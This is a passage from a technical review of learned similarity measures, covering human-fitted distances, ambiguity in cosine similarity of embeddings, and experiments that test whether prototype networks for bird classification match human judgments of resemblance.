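where a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. The matrix works somewhat like Nosofsky's attention weights, applied to directions of the latent space.

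A version of DINOv2 that other researchers had already tuned to human judgements predicted 57.7 per cent of people's choices. A further fixed transformation raised this to 59.8 per cent, and adding the context raised it to 68.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the distance vary with context.

Part of the gain may come from how Born and colleagues built the task. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues used the central picture as the context and grouped the two picked pictures with one that nobody had picked, which became the correct odd one out. A model given the context can pick the picture least like it, which would help even if context had no effect on how people judge similarity. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion assumes the two picked pictures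 are more like each other than like the rest.

### Can the best-fitting model be the wrong one?

When researchers fit several networks to human answers and one predicts best, it is tempting to conclude that its features are the most like people's. Nobody can check this conclusion directly, because nobody knows what features people use. Avitan and Golan therefore replaced the people with a network whose features they did know, and tested whether the usual method would identify it. They proceeded as follows:

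1. They fitted a separate W for each of 20 networks to 4.5 million answers from THINGS.
2. They set each network's temperature so that its answers would vary as much as people's do. One person's answer matches the most common answer among others 67.8 per cent of the time.
3. They chose one fitted network as the source and drew artificial answers from its predicted probabilities, using new combinations of three pictures.
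4. They fitted all 20 networks to these artificial answers from scratch. The source had to start again too, without its earlier W.
5. They tested which network best predicted further artificial answers, about pictures that had played no part in the fitting. The method succeeded if the winner was the source.

Each of the 20 networks was the source for 30 different samples of pictures, giving 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would find the source 5 per cent of the time. The method found it in fewer than 20 per cent of simulations with a few thousand training answers, less than half with about 100,000 (a typical size for a small experiment), and under 80 per cent with 4.2 million.

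A common mistake was for a version of OpenAI's CLIP to win when another network had produced the answers. Four of the 20 networks were so hard to recover that, on average, more than one competitor predicted their answers better than they did themselves.

The method did no better when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 outputs, which suggests that the errors did not arise because networks with more outputs have a larger W and so more freedom to fit. Adding ten more networks lowered the method's success rate to about 70 per cent. Even when the winner only had to share the source's type of training (on labels, on images alone or on images with captions), it did so in just 73.7 per cent of cases.

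A network can lose at predicting its own answers because the answers contain a lot of random variation and the fitting penalty holds W close to a plain rescaling of the original outputs. If a network needed a large change to match people in step 1, the fit in step 4 has to recover that change, while a rival that was already close needs only a small one. Avitan and Golan's analysis supports this explanation. Sources were harder to recover if the first fit had greatly rearranged the distances between their pictures, or if their fitted outputs varied along many directions. On a scale where 0 means no rearrangement, CLIP, which often won, scored 0.17 and DINOv2 scored 0.54.

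### Predicting people or telling models apart

Giving W less freedom, the obvious remedy, makes the predictions worse. The table shows how well the 20 networks predicted people's real answers at three levels of freedom.

| What fitting can change | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% |
| The weight of each output | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Weights and mixtures of outputs | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |

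When the fitted distance has more freedom, all the networks improve, but the gap between the best and the worst shrinks from 16.8 points to 8.9. Avitan and Golan repeated their simulations at several levels of freedom and consistently found that the settings that predicted answers best were the worst at identifying their source. A researcher who chose a method only by its predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one least useful for determining which network resembles people.

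There are good reasons to allow some fitting. A network could process images much as people do but weight its features differently, and people also differ from one another. If the only aim is to predict human judgements, as in checking the quality of compressed images, the underlying features don't need to be human-like.

The difference between an encoder's own distances and its fitted distances matters for an explanation. A second encoder could, without any fitting, represent the dog as (1, 2), the cat as (0, 2) and the football as (1, 0). The first encoder reached these coordinates only after W halved the grass output and doubled the animal output. The two would then give identical predictions, so no number of human answers about these pictures could distinguish them. But without W, the first encoder still matches the dog with the football, while the second matches it with the cat. Someone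 who saw only the fitted predictions would wrongly assume that both encoders group pictures by animal.

When a fitted distance predicts people's judgements well, it therefore shows only that the encoder's output contains enough information for a linear transformation to reproduce those judgements. This is a much weaker result than showing that the network's own features resemble people's, especially when the transformation is large. For an encoder with 1,024 outputs, W contains more than a million adjustable numbers. A good fit also doesn't show whether the classifier uses this information as people would.

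Avitan and Golan's percentages depend on which networks they included. Still, they found the source among 20 candidates nearly 80 per cent of the time, which is far better than chance, so comparing fitted networks has some value. The simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates, which is never the case in a study of people. The problem doesn't affect measurements made without fitting, such as Vera's, where human-like similarities can't come from W.

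### Ways around the trade-off

Avitan and Golan propose changes to the pictures, the fitting and the networks. Randomly chosen pictures often fail to distinguish between networks because many different features lead to the same answer. Choosing pictures on which the networks disagree would make each human judgement more informative.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, tried this with faces, training six networks of the same design on different tasks, such as identifying people or reconstructing images. Across three experiments, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. Guo and colleagues fitted no weights, though they used other participants' answers to choose the best layer of each network. When the pairs were random computer-generated faces seen from the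 front, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than any other. When the pairs were ones on which the networks disagreed, four of the six predicted the judgements clearly better than the other two. A tie on random pairs may therefore reflect the choice of pictures more than equivalence between the networks. The two weaker networks had both trained on synthetic faces, and their counterparts trained on real photographs did better. Even the best networks predicted people's judgements less well than other people's judgements did.

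Researchers can also restrict the fitting without fixing the distance completely. They can forbid negative values, so that one feature can't cancel out another. Or they can allow only the kinds of adjustment needed to turn one person's judgements into another's, since a network that needs much larger changes probably differs from people in more than which features it emphasises.

The most thorough change is to build human-like similarity into the network during training, so that little or no fitting is needed afterwards. A prototype network would then compute its classification scores with the human-fitted distance itself. The displayed match would be the one that produced the decision, and it would also be more likely to look right to a person. But if the designers tested the network on the same human answers they had trained it on, good agreement would again show only that training had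 worked. They would need new judgements about new pictures, from people whose answers were not used in training.

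## Whether a learned distance has one correct value

Two encoders can make identical predictions about which pictures people find alike, yet compute different distances between those pictures. Distances can also differ between models trained without human answers, because a training loss depends on a model's outputs, and several arrangements of the latent space may produce the same outputs. The distances in an explanation then depend partly on which arrangement training happened to reach, and an equally good model could have produced different ones.

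### The same predictions with different similarities

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied a case of matrix factorization, a method for recommending films and other items, that is simple enough to solve exactly. The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each film, where a 1 means the user watched the film. Training fits two matrices A and B, with k columns each, so that XABᵀ is close to X. Each row of XA holds one user's k coordinates, and each row of B holds one film's. The predicted interest of a user in a film is the dot product of their coordinates.

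Many people then also use the coordinates to compare films. They usually take the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two films' lists of coordinates. It is 1 for films in the same direction, 0 for films at right angles and −1 for films in opposite directions.

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties, in which ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries and λ sets the penalty's weight:

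Penalty 1: λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Penalty 2: λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

With penalty 1, the whole loss depends on A and B only through their product. Choose a positive number dᵢ for each latent dimension, place these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D, and replace A by AD and B by BD⁻¹. The product stays the same:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

If we multiply the users' coordinates in each dimension i by dᵢ and divide the films' coordinates by dᵢ, every prediction stays the same. But the dot product of two films b and c changes from Σ bᵢcᵢ to Σ bᵢcᵢ/dᵢ², and their cosine similarity changes too. The order of distances can also change, because each dimension has its own factor. Shrinking the whole latent space by a single factor would preserve that order.

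In an invented example with two films, 15 of 19 users watched both, two watched only the first and two only the second. With λ = 8 and two latent dimensions, the best ABᵀ has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere. For a user who watched only the first film, the model therefore predicts 0.5 for that film and 0.3 for the second. Every row of this table gives exactly those predictions.

| d₁ and d₂ | Film 1 | Film 2 | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance |
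|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.632, 0.316) | (0.632, −0.316) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.894 and 0.447 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 1.118 and 2.236 | (0.566, 0.141) | (0.566, −0.141) | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 and 0.5 | (0.316, 0.632) | (0.316, −0.632) | −0.60 | 1.26 |

The second row illustrates a general result. When the model has as many dimensions as films, some choice of D puts all the films at right angles to one another, so each film is similar only to itself. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result". In the example, the two films have a similarity of zero even though 15 of the 19 users watched both.

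Models in use have far fewer dimensions than items, so Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50 latent dimensions. They trained with penalty 1 and compared three reasonable scalings of the result. The similarities between items looked very different under each scaling, although the predictions were the same.

### Why a unique answer can still be arbitrary

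Penalty 2 removes this freedom because it penalizes the users' and films' coordinates separately. Suppose that in one dimension the squared coordinates add up to 9 for users and 1 for films. Rescaling by d makes that dimension's penalty λ(9d² + 1/d²), which is 10λ at d = 1 and falls to its minimum of 6λ at d² = 1/3. Each dimension has only one best scale, so training determines the coordinates up to rotations and reflections, which change neither angles nor distances.

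For the same 19 users, the cosine similarity of the two films now has one value for each λ:

| λ | Near 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The viewing records are the same throughout this table. Designers normally choose λ to make predictions accurate, and the similarity is a side effect of that choice. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique scaling gives the best similarities. They also cite experiments in which penalty 1 predicted new data better than penalty 2, so a designer who switches to penalty 2 to get unique similarities may lose accuracy.

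*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training on dot products and then reporting angles. The remedy is to keep every film's coordinates at length 1 during training, because rescaling the dimensions would then usually break that constraint. Normalising the lengths after training doesn't help. Cosine similarity already ignores length, so the values for the rescaled films would still range from −0.60 to 0.88.

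The proof doesn't cover the case where a stretch in one dimension offsets a shrink in another. For example, two films at (0.894, ±0.447) have length 1, and they still do if they are rescaled to (0.632, ±0.775). If the users' coordinates are rescaled to compensate, the predictions stay the same, but the films' cosine similarity changes from 0.60 to −0.20. Having many films in varied directions would make such an offset impossible, so the remedy should work in most real models. It makes the angles unique for a given set of predictions, but doesn't ensure that they match what people find similar.

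### Measuring distance along the decoded images

Steck and colleagues also suggest comparing things in the original data space instead of the latent space. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) developed a more general version of this idea for models with a decoder. They accept that latent coordinates are arbitrary and look for a distance that must be the same in all equally good models.

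Two maps of the same hills may stretch different regions, so a ruler laid on the paper gives different answers. The length of a trail on the ground is the same whichever map a walker uses to plan it. In a model with a decoder, the latent space is the map, and the decoder links each point of the map to an image. The length of a latent path is then the total amount by which the image changes along it. To compute the distance between two latent points:

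1. Draw a path between them and decode many closely spaced points on it.
2. Measure the pixel distance between each image and the next, and add these distances up.
3. Repeat for other paths and keep the smallest total.

As the steps become shorter, the total approaches an integral. For a decoder g and a path γ(t), the distance is

d(a, b) = min over paths γ from a to b of ∫ ‖(d/dt) g(γ(t))‖ dt

The earlier handwritten 1, a column of 20 white pixels, can stand in column 1, 4 or 9. One model encodes the column number, so the straight-line distances between neighbouring images in its encoding are 3 and 5. Another encodes the square root of the column number, so both distances are 1. If the stroke fades smoothly from one column into the next as it slides, each column it moves adds √40, or about 6.3, to the length of the path through pixel space. The path lengths are therefore about 19 and 32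 under both models. The direct pixel distance is about 6.3 for every pair, because strokes in different columns never overlap.

The theorem covers two models that generate the same distribution of data. The path distance between the latent points of any two images is the same in both, under four assumptions:

- The latent space is closed and bounded.
- The decoder is smooth and never sends two latent points to the same image.
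- A small step in any latent direction changes the image.
- Both decoders can produce exactly the same set of images.

The proof maps each latent point of the first model to the point of the second that decodes to the same image. Every path in the first model then corresponds to a path in the second that runs through the same images and has the same length, so the shortest paths between corresponding points are also equally long. Straight-line latent distance is not guaranteed to match between the models unless the decoded images form a surface with no intrinsic curvature, such as a rolled-up sheet of paper.

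To test the theorem, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. One experiment used three kinds of handwritten digit and a design that meets all the assumptions. The other used photographs of faces and an ordinary decoder, which may send two latent points to the same image. Path distances varied less than straight-line distances in both experiments, with t-statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. The paper's p-values of 1.00 are consistent with this because the expected result was the null hypothesis. The path distances still varied somewhat, as expected when models fit the data only approximately.

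A distance can also be the same in every model and still be useless. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 between a point and itself and 1 between any two different points. They consider path length more meaningful because it follows changes in the data, but acknowledge that it depends on how one measures those changes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) objects that pixel distance fits human perception badly and reacts to changes too small to see, and that the latent distance inherits both faults. Replacing pixel distance with a distance fitted to human judgements would give different path lengths that are just as unique. Path distance therefore has one correct value only after someone has decided what counts as a change in an image, much as Goodman argued that a claim of similarity must state the respect in which things are similar.

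### What carries over to prototype networks

The rescaling trick doesn't transfer directly to ProtoPNet. A recommender compares users with films, and its predictions don't use the similarity between two films. ProtoPNet computes its predictions from the same distances it displays, so stretching one latent dimension for both patches and prototypes would change the scores.

Training rewards the right species name, and different scores can lead to the same name. Suppose one network gives a photograph 4 points for matching the head of its species and 2 for matching the wing, while another gives it 2 and 4. With equal weights, both totals are 6. The networks agree on the species but disagree about which part of the bird matched best.

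Some of this freedom remains even when the distances stay fixed. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, froze the encoder and prototypes of trained ProtoPNets and searched for all last-layer weights that kept the loss low. In 18 combinations of image collection and encoder, they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes while test accuracy stayed steady. In one network, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different. These models have the same distances but give different weights to the matches. The full set of low-loss models, in which the encoder and prototypes also vary, is too large to compute, but it contains all of these models and presumably many with other distances.

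Research on ordinary classifiers suggests how much the distances could vary. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every image. If there are more classes than latent dimensions and both models use all of those dimensions, an invertible linear transformation maps one model's latent points to the other's. Such a transformation can stretch each dimension by a different amount, so it need not preserve distances.

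Nielsen and colleagues then proved that nearly equal predictions guarantee even less than equal ones. They constructed pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close but whose latent points are not related by any linear transformation. They found something similar in networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. These networks had only two latent dimensions, which forces classes into an order that a larger space would not need. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

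Path distance could in principle replace straight-line distance in the 2017 prototype network, which has a decoder. But that network classifies by straight-line distance, so path lengths computed afterwards would not describe its decisions. The designers would have to build path distance into the classifier, and computing it means solving an optimisation problem for every pair of points. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, found an approximation that takes little computation. They measured how much the decoded image changed along the straight line between two points in latent space. With only eight steps along the line, this measure ranked pairs of points almost exactly as the shortest path did.

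ProtoPNet has no decoder, and each of the two available substitutes has a drawback. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to encoders that send different images to different latent points. Such an encoder can be run in reverse on real images, which makes it a kind of decoder, but the paper's experiments used models with actual decoders. Path distances correlated above 0.97 between models with different assumptions about the latent space, while correlations for straight-line distances reached only 0.71 on handwritten digits and 0.61 on pictures of clothing.

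Within-class collapse undermines the condition on encoders, because it moves different images to nearly the same point. Even without collapse, the method would not explain a classification. The distance it recovers is the length of the shortest path through the set of possible images, which depends only on the data and the pixel measure. That distance is the same for every encoder that meets the condition, whether the encoder compares heads by shape or by compression traces, so it carries no information about how a particular network compares birds.

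Yu and colleagues treat a classifier's last layers as the decoder, so that the distance still depends on the network. The length of a path is then the total change in the class scores along it. This distance reflects the network's decisions, but two images with the same class scores can be close together however different they look. They warn that neural collapse may cause problems for a version based on class probabilities. As an alternative, they train extra layers to distinguish every training image from every other, though the original classification doesn't use those layers.

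### What agreement between training runs shows

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish representations that are consistent across training runs from those that are consistently "correct", meaning that they recover some real factor behind the data. They proved that the latent points in a network's inner layers are nearly the same in every run, apart from a rotation, reflection or shift, if training determines the network's outputs and the later layers barely distort distances.

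Real classifiers only roughly satisfy this. Nelson and colleagues took two separately trained ResNet-18 networks and matched their latent spaces using the best rotation and overall scale. Corresponding points were still, on average, 20.6 per cent of the latent space's diameter apart. Errors of that size could easily change which of several similar prototypes is nearest.

Suppose someone trains ten ProtoPNets from different random starting points and finds the training patch that each one matches to the same new photograph. If the patches differ, the match depends partly on the starting point. Each score is still an accurate measure of what its own network computed, but a claim that one bird's head resembles another's should not change with the starting point.

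If all ten networks select the same patch, the match is unlikely to be chance. But the networks share their photographs, labels and loss, any of which could explain it. Ten fully collapsed networks would all place the same birds close together, because their distances would depend only on whether two birds had the same label. If the photographs of one species all had compression traces, all ten networks might rely on those traces. Changing the compression of the photographs could reveal this, but changing the random starting point would not.

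## Test cases built to separate the model's similarity from the viewer's

If a network's measure of similarity matches a viewer's, a change too faint to see should not affect its matches, and replacing its prototypes with pictures of something else should ruin its predictions. Researchers have built test cases of both kinds, and prototype networks have mostly failed them.

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed that two patches should be similar to the network if and only if they look similar to a person, and they tested ProtoPNet against this condition. A network can violate it by assigning high similarity to patches that look nothing alike, or low similarity to patches that a person can hardly tell apart. They designed one experiment for each kind of failure.

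### Moving a match from head to stomach

The first experiment starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and explains sensibly, for instance by matching the bird's head with a prototype of a head. The experimenters then take these steps:

1. They pick a place where the match would make no sense, such as the stomach.
2. They compute how the pixels that matter for the two places affect the prototype's score at each.
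3. They nudge those pixels to increase the score at the stomach minus the score at the head.
4. They repeat this 40 times, never letting a colour value move more than 8/255 from its original, or about 3 per cent of the full range.

A person can't see the difference between the two photographs. In the published examples, which cover three encoders, the network still classifies the species correctly but now locates the prototype in an absurd place. One bird's stomach gets a higher similarity score with the prototypical head than its real head did before. The scores are above 4, which Hoffmann and colleagues regard as very high for these networks.

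The encoders are evidently sensitive to small changes in their input, since a 3 per cent change in the pixels can move the encoding of a stomach image to that of a head image. Two images can therefore be close in latent space without looking alike.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested such changes on 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks. The changes succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs with the smaller network, ResNet-18, and on 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

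These rates are for an easier task than moving a match from the head to the stomach. The experimenters tried the five best-matching prototypes for each photograph and counted a success if the match for any of them moved. The new location could be any other cell of the 7 by 7 grid, including one right next to the original. It only had to outscore the original cell, which can happen because the original cell's score fell. If the five attempts on a photograph were independent, each would need to succeed only about 41 per cent of the time to produce a rate of 93.0 per cent. That is still far too often to treat a match as proof of resemblance, but the 93.0 per cent rate doesn't mean that nine in ten explanations can be made absurd.

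The experiment also gives no estimate of how often absurd matches occur in ordinary photographs, because the noise was computed to produce them.

### Compression traces in half the species

The second experiment uses JPEG compression instead of specially computed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species at 20 per cent quality. The compression leaves traces that people barely notice. Something similar could easily happen by accident, for example if a hospital scanned healthy and sick patients on different machines.

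They tested each network twice, first with the same species compressed as in training and then with no compression. The table also shows ordinary networks, which were not trained on the compressed files, and networks trained with a remedy.

| Encoder | Ordinary training, ordinary photographs | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Same networks, no compression in testing | Random compression in training, none in testing |
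|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the traces lowered these networks' accuracy by 31 to 36 percentage points. Half the species had no traces to remove, so their photographs were identical in both tests and the networks must have given the same answers for them. The entire loss therefore comes from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. With the traces present, accuracy was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than after ordinary training, so the traces seem to have helped. A network that detects compression can rule out 100 species at once, which would explain the gain.

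The matches changed along with the predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply between the compressed and uncompressed versions of a photograph. In the three photographs they examined in detail, one for each encoder, the top few prototypes generally did not stay at the top, so the explanation would have named different ones.

The explanation for the compressed photograph is more worrying for a viewer, because the two heads do look alike even though the high score depends on compression. Asking people whether the patches look alike would not reveal that dependence.

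The remedy was to compress each training photograph with a 50 per cent chance, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy then differed by less than 2 points between compressed and uncompressed test photographs, and the scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. The remedy was effective and lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points compared with ordinary training, but someone has to know about the compression before they can apply it.

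### Pixels outside the frame

The score for a framed part of a photograph may depend on pixels outside the frame, because a much larger region feeds into each cell of ProtoPNet's grid. A viewer who sees a frame around a bird's head will still assume that the score came from the pixels inside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by changing only the pixels outside the frame.

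For each test photograph of a bird, they found the best-matching prototype and drew the usual frame. They then searched for the change outside the frame that would lower the prototype's score the most. If the score depended only on the framed area shown to the viewer, no such change would affect it.

They trained ProtoPNet three times with a ResNet-34 encoder and averaged the results. The best match lost 23.7 per cent of its score, so a score of 4.0 would fall to about 3.05. On average, 13.5 more prototypes from other species outscored it than before. Accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. The frame itself moved less dramatically. Sacha and colleagues measure its movement as

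1 − (area shared by both frames) / (area covered by either frame)

and the average was 24.0 per cent. Two frames of equal size would give that figure if they overlapped by about 86 per cent. So the frame usually stayed near the same part of the bird, while its score depended noticeably on things elsewhere in the photograph.

The size of the effect depends on the design. With VGG-16, an encoder whose cells each take in a smaller area, ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0 per cent. TesNet, a related network that projects patches onto its prototypes instead of measuring straight-line distance, had a drop of 3.4 per cent. The drop stayed small when the researchers retrained TesNet without its special training terms, so they suspected that its similarity formula was the main reason.

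Training can also reduce the problem. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise, so the network could not count on seeing the whole bird. This alone cut the drop in score from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent. They also added a term to the loss that compares two passes through the network, one with the full photograph and one with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out:

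alignment loss = ‖s − s̄‖

Here, s is the prototype's map of scores for the full photograph and s̄ is its map for the masked one. With both changes, the drop shrank to 1.7 per cent and accuracy was 76.5 per cent, almost the same as at the start. The extra pass made training take about 40 per cent longer.

This makes the frame show more accurately where the evidence is, but it doesn't make the patch inside the frame resemble the prototype. A network that relied on compression traces could pass this test perfectly, as long as the traces it used were inside the frame.

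### A bird classifier with car prototypes

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) altered the prototypes and kept the photographs, whereas the experiments so far did the reverse. It used ProtoViT, a newer network in which each prototype consists of up to four small patches and similarity depends on angles. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT uses projection, but Baniecki and Biecek searched for the nearest patches in photographs of cars instead of birds.

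The simplest version used car photographs for projection during training, with each car assigned to a bird species at random. A more careful version first trained the network normally on birds, then replaced each finished prototype with the car patch closest to it and retrained the last layer to fit the new prototypes. The careful version was also tried with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that the classifier had never seen. The table shows how accurately each network then identified the original 200 bird species, averaged over five runs.

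| Encoder | Prototypes from its own birds | From unfamiliar birds, swapped after training | From cars, used during training | From cars, swapped after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, replacing every bird prototype with part of a car lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The resulting explanations were absurd. When the DeiT-Small network classified a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, its most important evidence was that the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

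The result shows that projection does not guarantee a close match, because it displays the nearest patch in a collection however far away that patch is. Searching among photographs of cars removes the usual restriction to photographs of the right species. Under that restriction, each displayed prototype shows the right kind of bird whatever the prototype responds to, and a new bird of that species will tend to look like it. Some of the visible resemblance in an ordinary explanation may therefore come from the restriction and not from the learned distance.

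A network can recognise birds by comparing them with cars, probably in much the same way that you can work out your position on a flat map from your distances to three landmarks. The landmarks can be anything, as long as they are not in a line. The network computes similarities to 2,000 fixed points, which together give a lot of information about where a bird's patches lie in latent space. The last layer can then learn which patterns of similarity go with which species. Baniecki and Biecek found that accuracy declined as they replaced more prototypes, and that retraining the last layer affected how much accuracy was lost.

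They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person. Nobody would project a bird classifier onto cars by accident, and anyone who looked at the prototypes would notice at once, so the display did expose the network's strange behavior. The swap to unfamiliar birds is more troubling, because the prototypes would still look plausible to most people.

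Some of the matches between birds and cars were also alike in colour. Black wings matched black car doors, and blue or red plumage matched blue or red bodywork. So the learned distance may well respond to colour, which is a visible likeness, but an explanation showing two birds' heads would suggest a different one. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading much into these examples, because people who look for a likeness between two patches usually find one.

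### A zero that counts against zero

A prototype can also look right and have the wrong effect on the decision. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) studied networks that tell handwritten zeros from all other digits. The networks are based on the 2017 design and have a decoder that turns each prototype into a picture. The researchers took four prototypes from a deeper network, fixed them in a simpler one, and trained the rest of the simpler network. It classified 99.83 per cent of the test images correctly.

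One of the four prototypes decoded to a clear 0. The 12 test images nearest to it were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly. So far, the learned distance matches the viewer's judgment. But when the researchers converted the prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, 66 per cent went to "others" and only 34 per cent to zero.

These weights multiply distances, so a larger share for "others" means that being close to the prototype favours "others". The two shares imply that each extra unit of squared distance from this prototype, an ordinary zero, shifts the balance towards the class "zero" by about two thirds of a point. For the 12 images nearest to it the distance is small, so most of the evidence that these images were zeros had to come from the other three prototypes.

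A single weight is hard to interpret when the distances vary together, and the prototype's role might look more reasonable alongside the other three. But a user who saw only the pictures would get that role backwards. In the 2017 network, a prototype that looked like a 2 had its strongest weights for 7 and 8, but there the designers could at least point to a shape the digits shared. ProtoPNet guards against this kind of mismatch by keeping its last-layer weights fixed while the encoder trains.

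An earlier experiment in the same paper, with all ten digits, is more relevant to the learned distance. García-Cuesta and colleagues placed prototypes at random points in latent space, froze them, and trained the encoder, decoder and last layer. The network reached about the same accuracy as with prototypes learned by a deeper network, and the random points decoded to sharp digits.

The prototypes in that network were fixed, so training must have brought the encoded images to them and taught the decoder to draw digits there. The picture of a prototype still fairly represents what the decoder produces at that point. But the point had no meaning until training built a latent space around it, so a short distance between prototype and data shows that training succeeded, even when the prototype was random.

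### Ordinary fragility and its remedies

One reply to these tests is that they reveal nothing special about prototypes. Researchers have long known that tiny, carefully computed changes can fool neural networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that both computed noise and compression are familiar weaknesses. Their own results support the reply, because the explanations were no more fragile than the predictions. When they aimed similar noise at the predicted species instead of the match, the accuracy of their standard networks fell to 0.0 per cent.

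However, even if noise can fool a classifier, we can still measure its accuracy on ordinary photographs, because someone has recorded the correct species. We can't check matches between patches this way, because nobody has recorded which patches look alike. The problem in the compression experiment can also arise without a deliberate attack, since collecting photographs from two sources is enough to cause it.

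The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds noise to each training photograph to mislead the network and still requires it to name the right species. This did help, as the table shows, although Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it was not guaranteed to, since it protects the predicted species and not the location of a match.

| Network | Training | Photographs with a moved match | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
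|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

The defence lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, which few users would accept. The comparison may also slightly overstate the defence's benefit. It tested each network only on photographs that the network classified correctly, and for a network with 56 per cent accuracy those are probably the easier ones. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) appeared.

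Another approach is to teach the network during training which changes a person would ignore. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap between latent and visible similarity to the use of class labels. In its example, pictures in one class contain a sun or a dog, and pictures in the other contain neither. A network like ProtoPNet is rewarded for giving pictures of the same class the same prototypes, so it could learn a single prototype for both suns and dogs. It would classify perfectly, but its explanations would match a dog to a sun.

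PIP-Net has no stored points and measures no distance to them. For each patch, its encoder outputs a list of numbers that add up to 1, one for each prototype, and each number works like the probability that the patch belongs to that prototype. Before training on class labels, the designers make two altered versions of every picture, choosing alterations after which people would still find the two similar. The network then minimises

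alignment loss = −average of log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the lists for the same patch in the two versions. Suppose there are two prototypes and the lists are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). Their product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the second list were (0.1, 0.9), the product would be 0.18 and the loss 1.71.

The network could make this loss zero by assigning every patch in every picture to the same prototype, much as a distance trained only on similar pairs can shrink to zero. A second term prevents this by penalising any prototype that appears in no picture in a training batch. Both terms remain when training on the labels begins.

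To test whether each prototype represented one thing, Nauta and colleagues checked how often the ten patches that matched it best contained the same labelled body part. On new photographs of birds, the average was 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.65 for PIP-Net with the same family of encoder. A more modern encoder raised PIP-Net's figure to 0.93. The altered pictures can't explain all of this consistency, because PIP-Net's two figures were only 0.29 and 0.60 after the first stage of training, before the network had seen any labels. Sharing a body part is also a looser requirement than looking alike, since any two wings would satisfy it.

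PIP-Net is immune to the trick with the cars, as Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge, because it has no projection step. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared three designs on test photographs with slightly changed brightness, contrast and colours, plus a little noise, blur and JPEG compression, all at once. PIP-Net's matches were the most stable in both place and strength. The order of its top prototypes still fluctuated, apparently because their scores were so close together.

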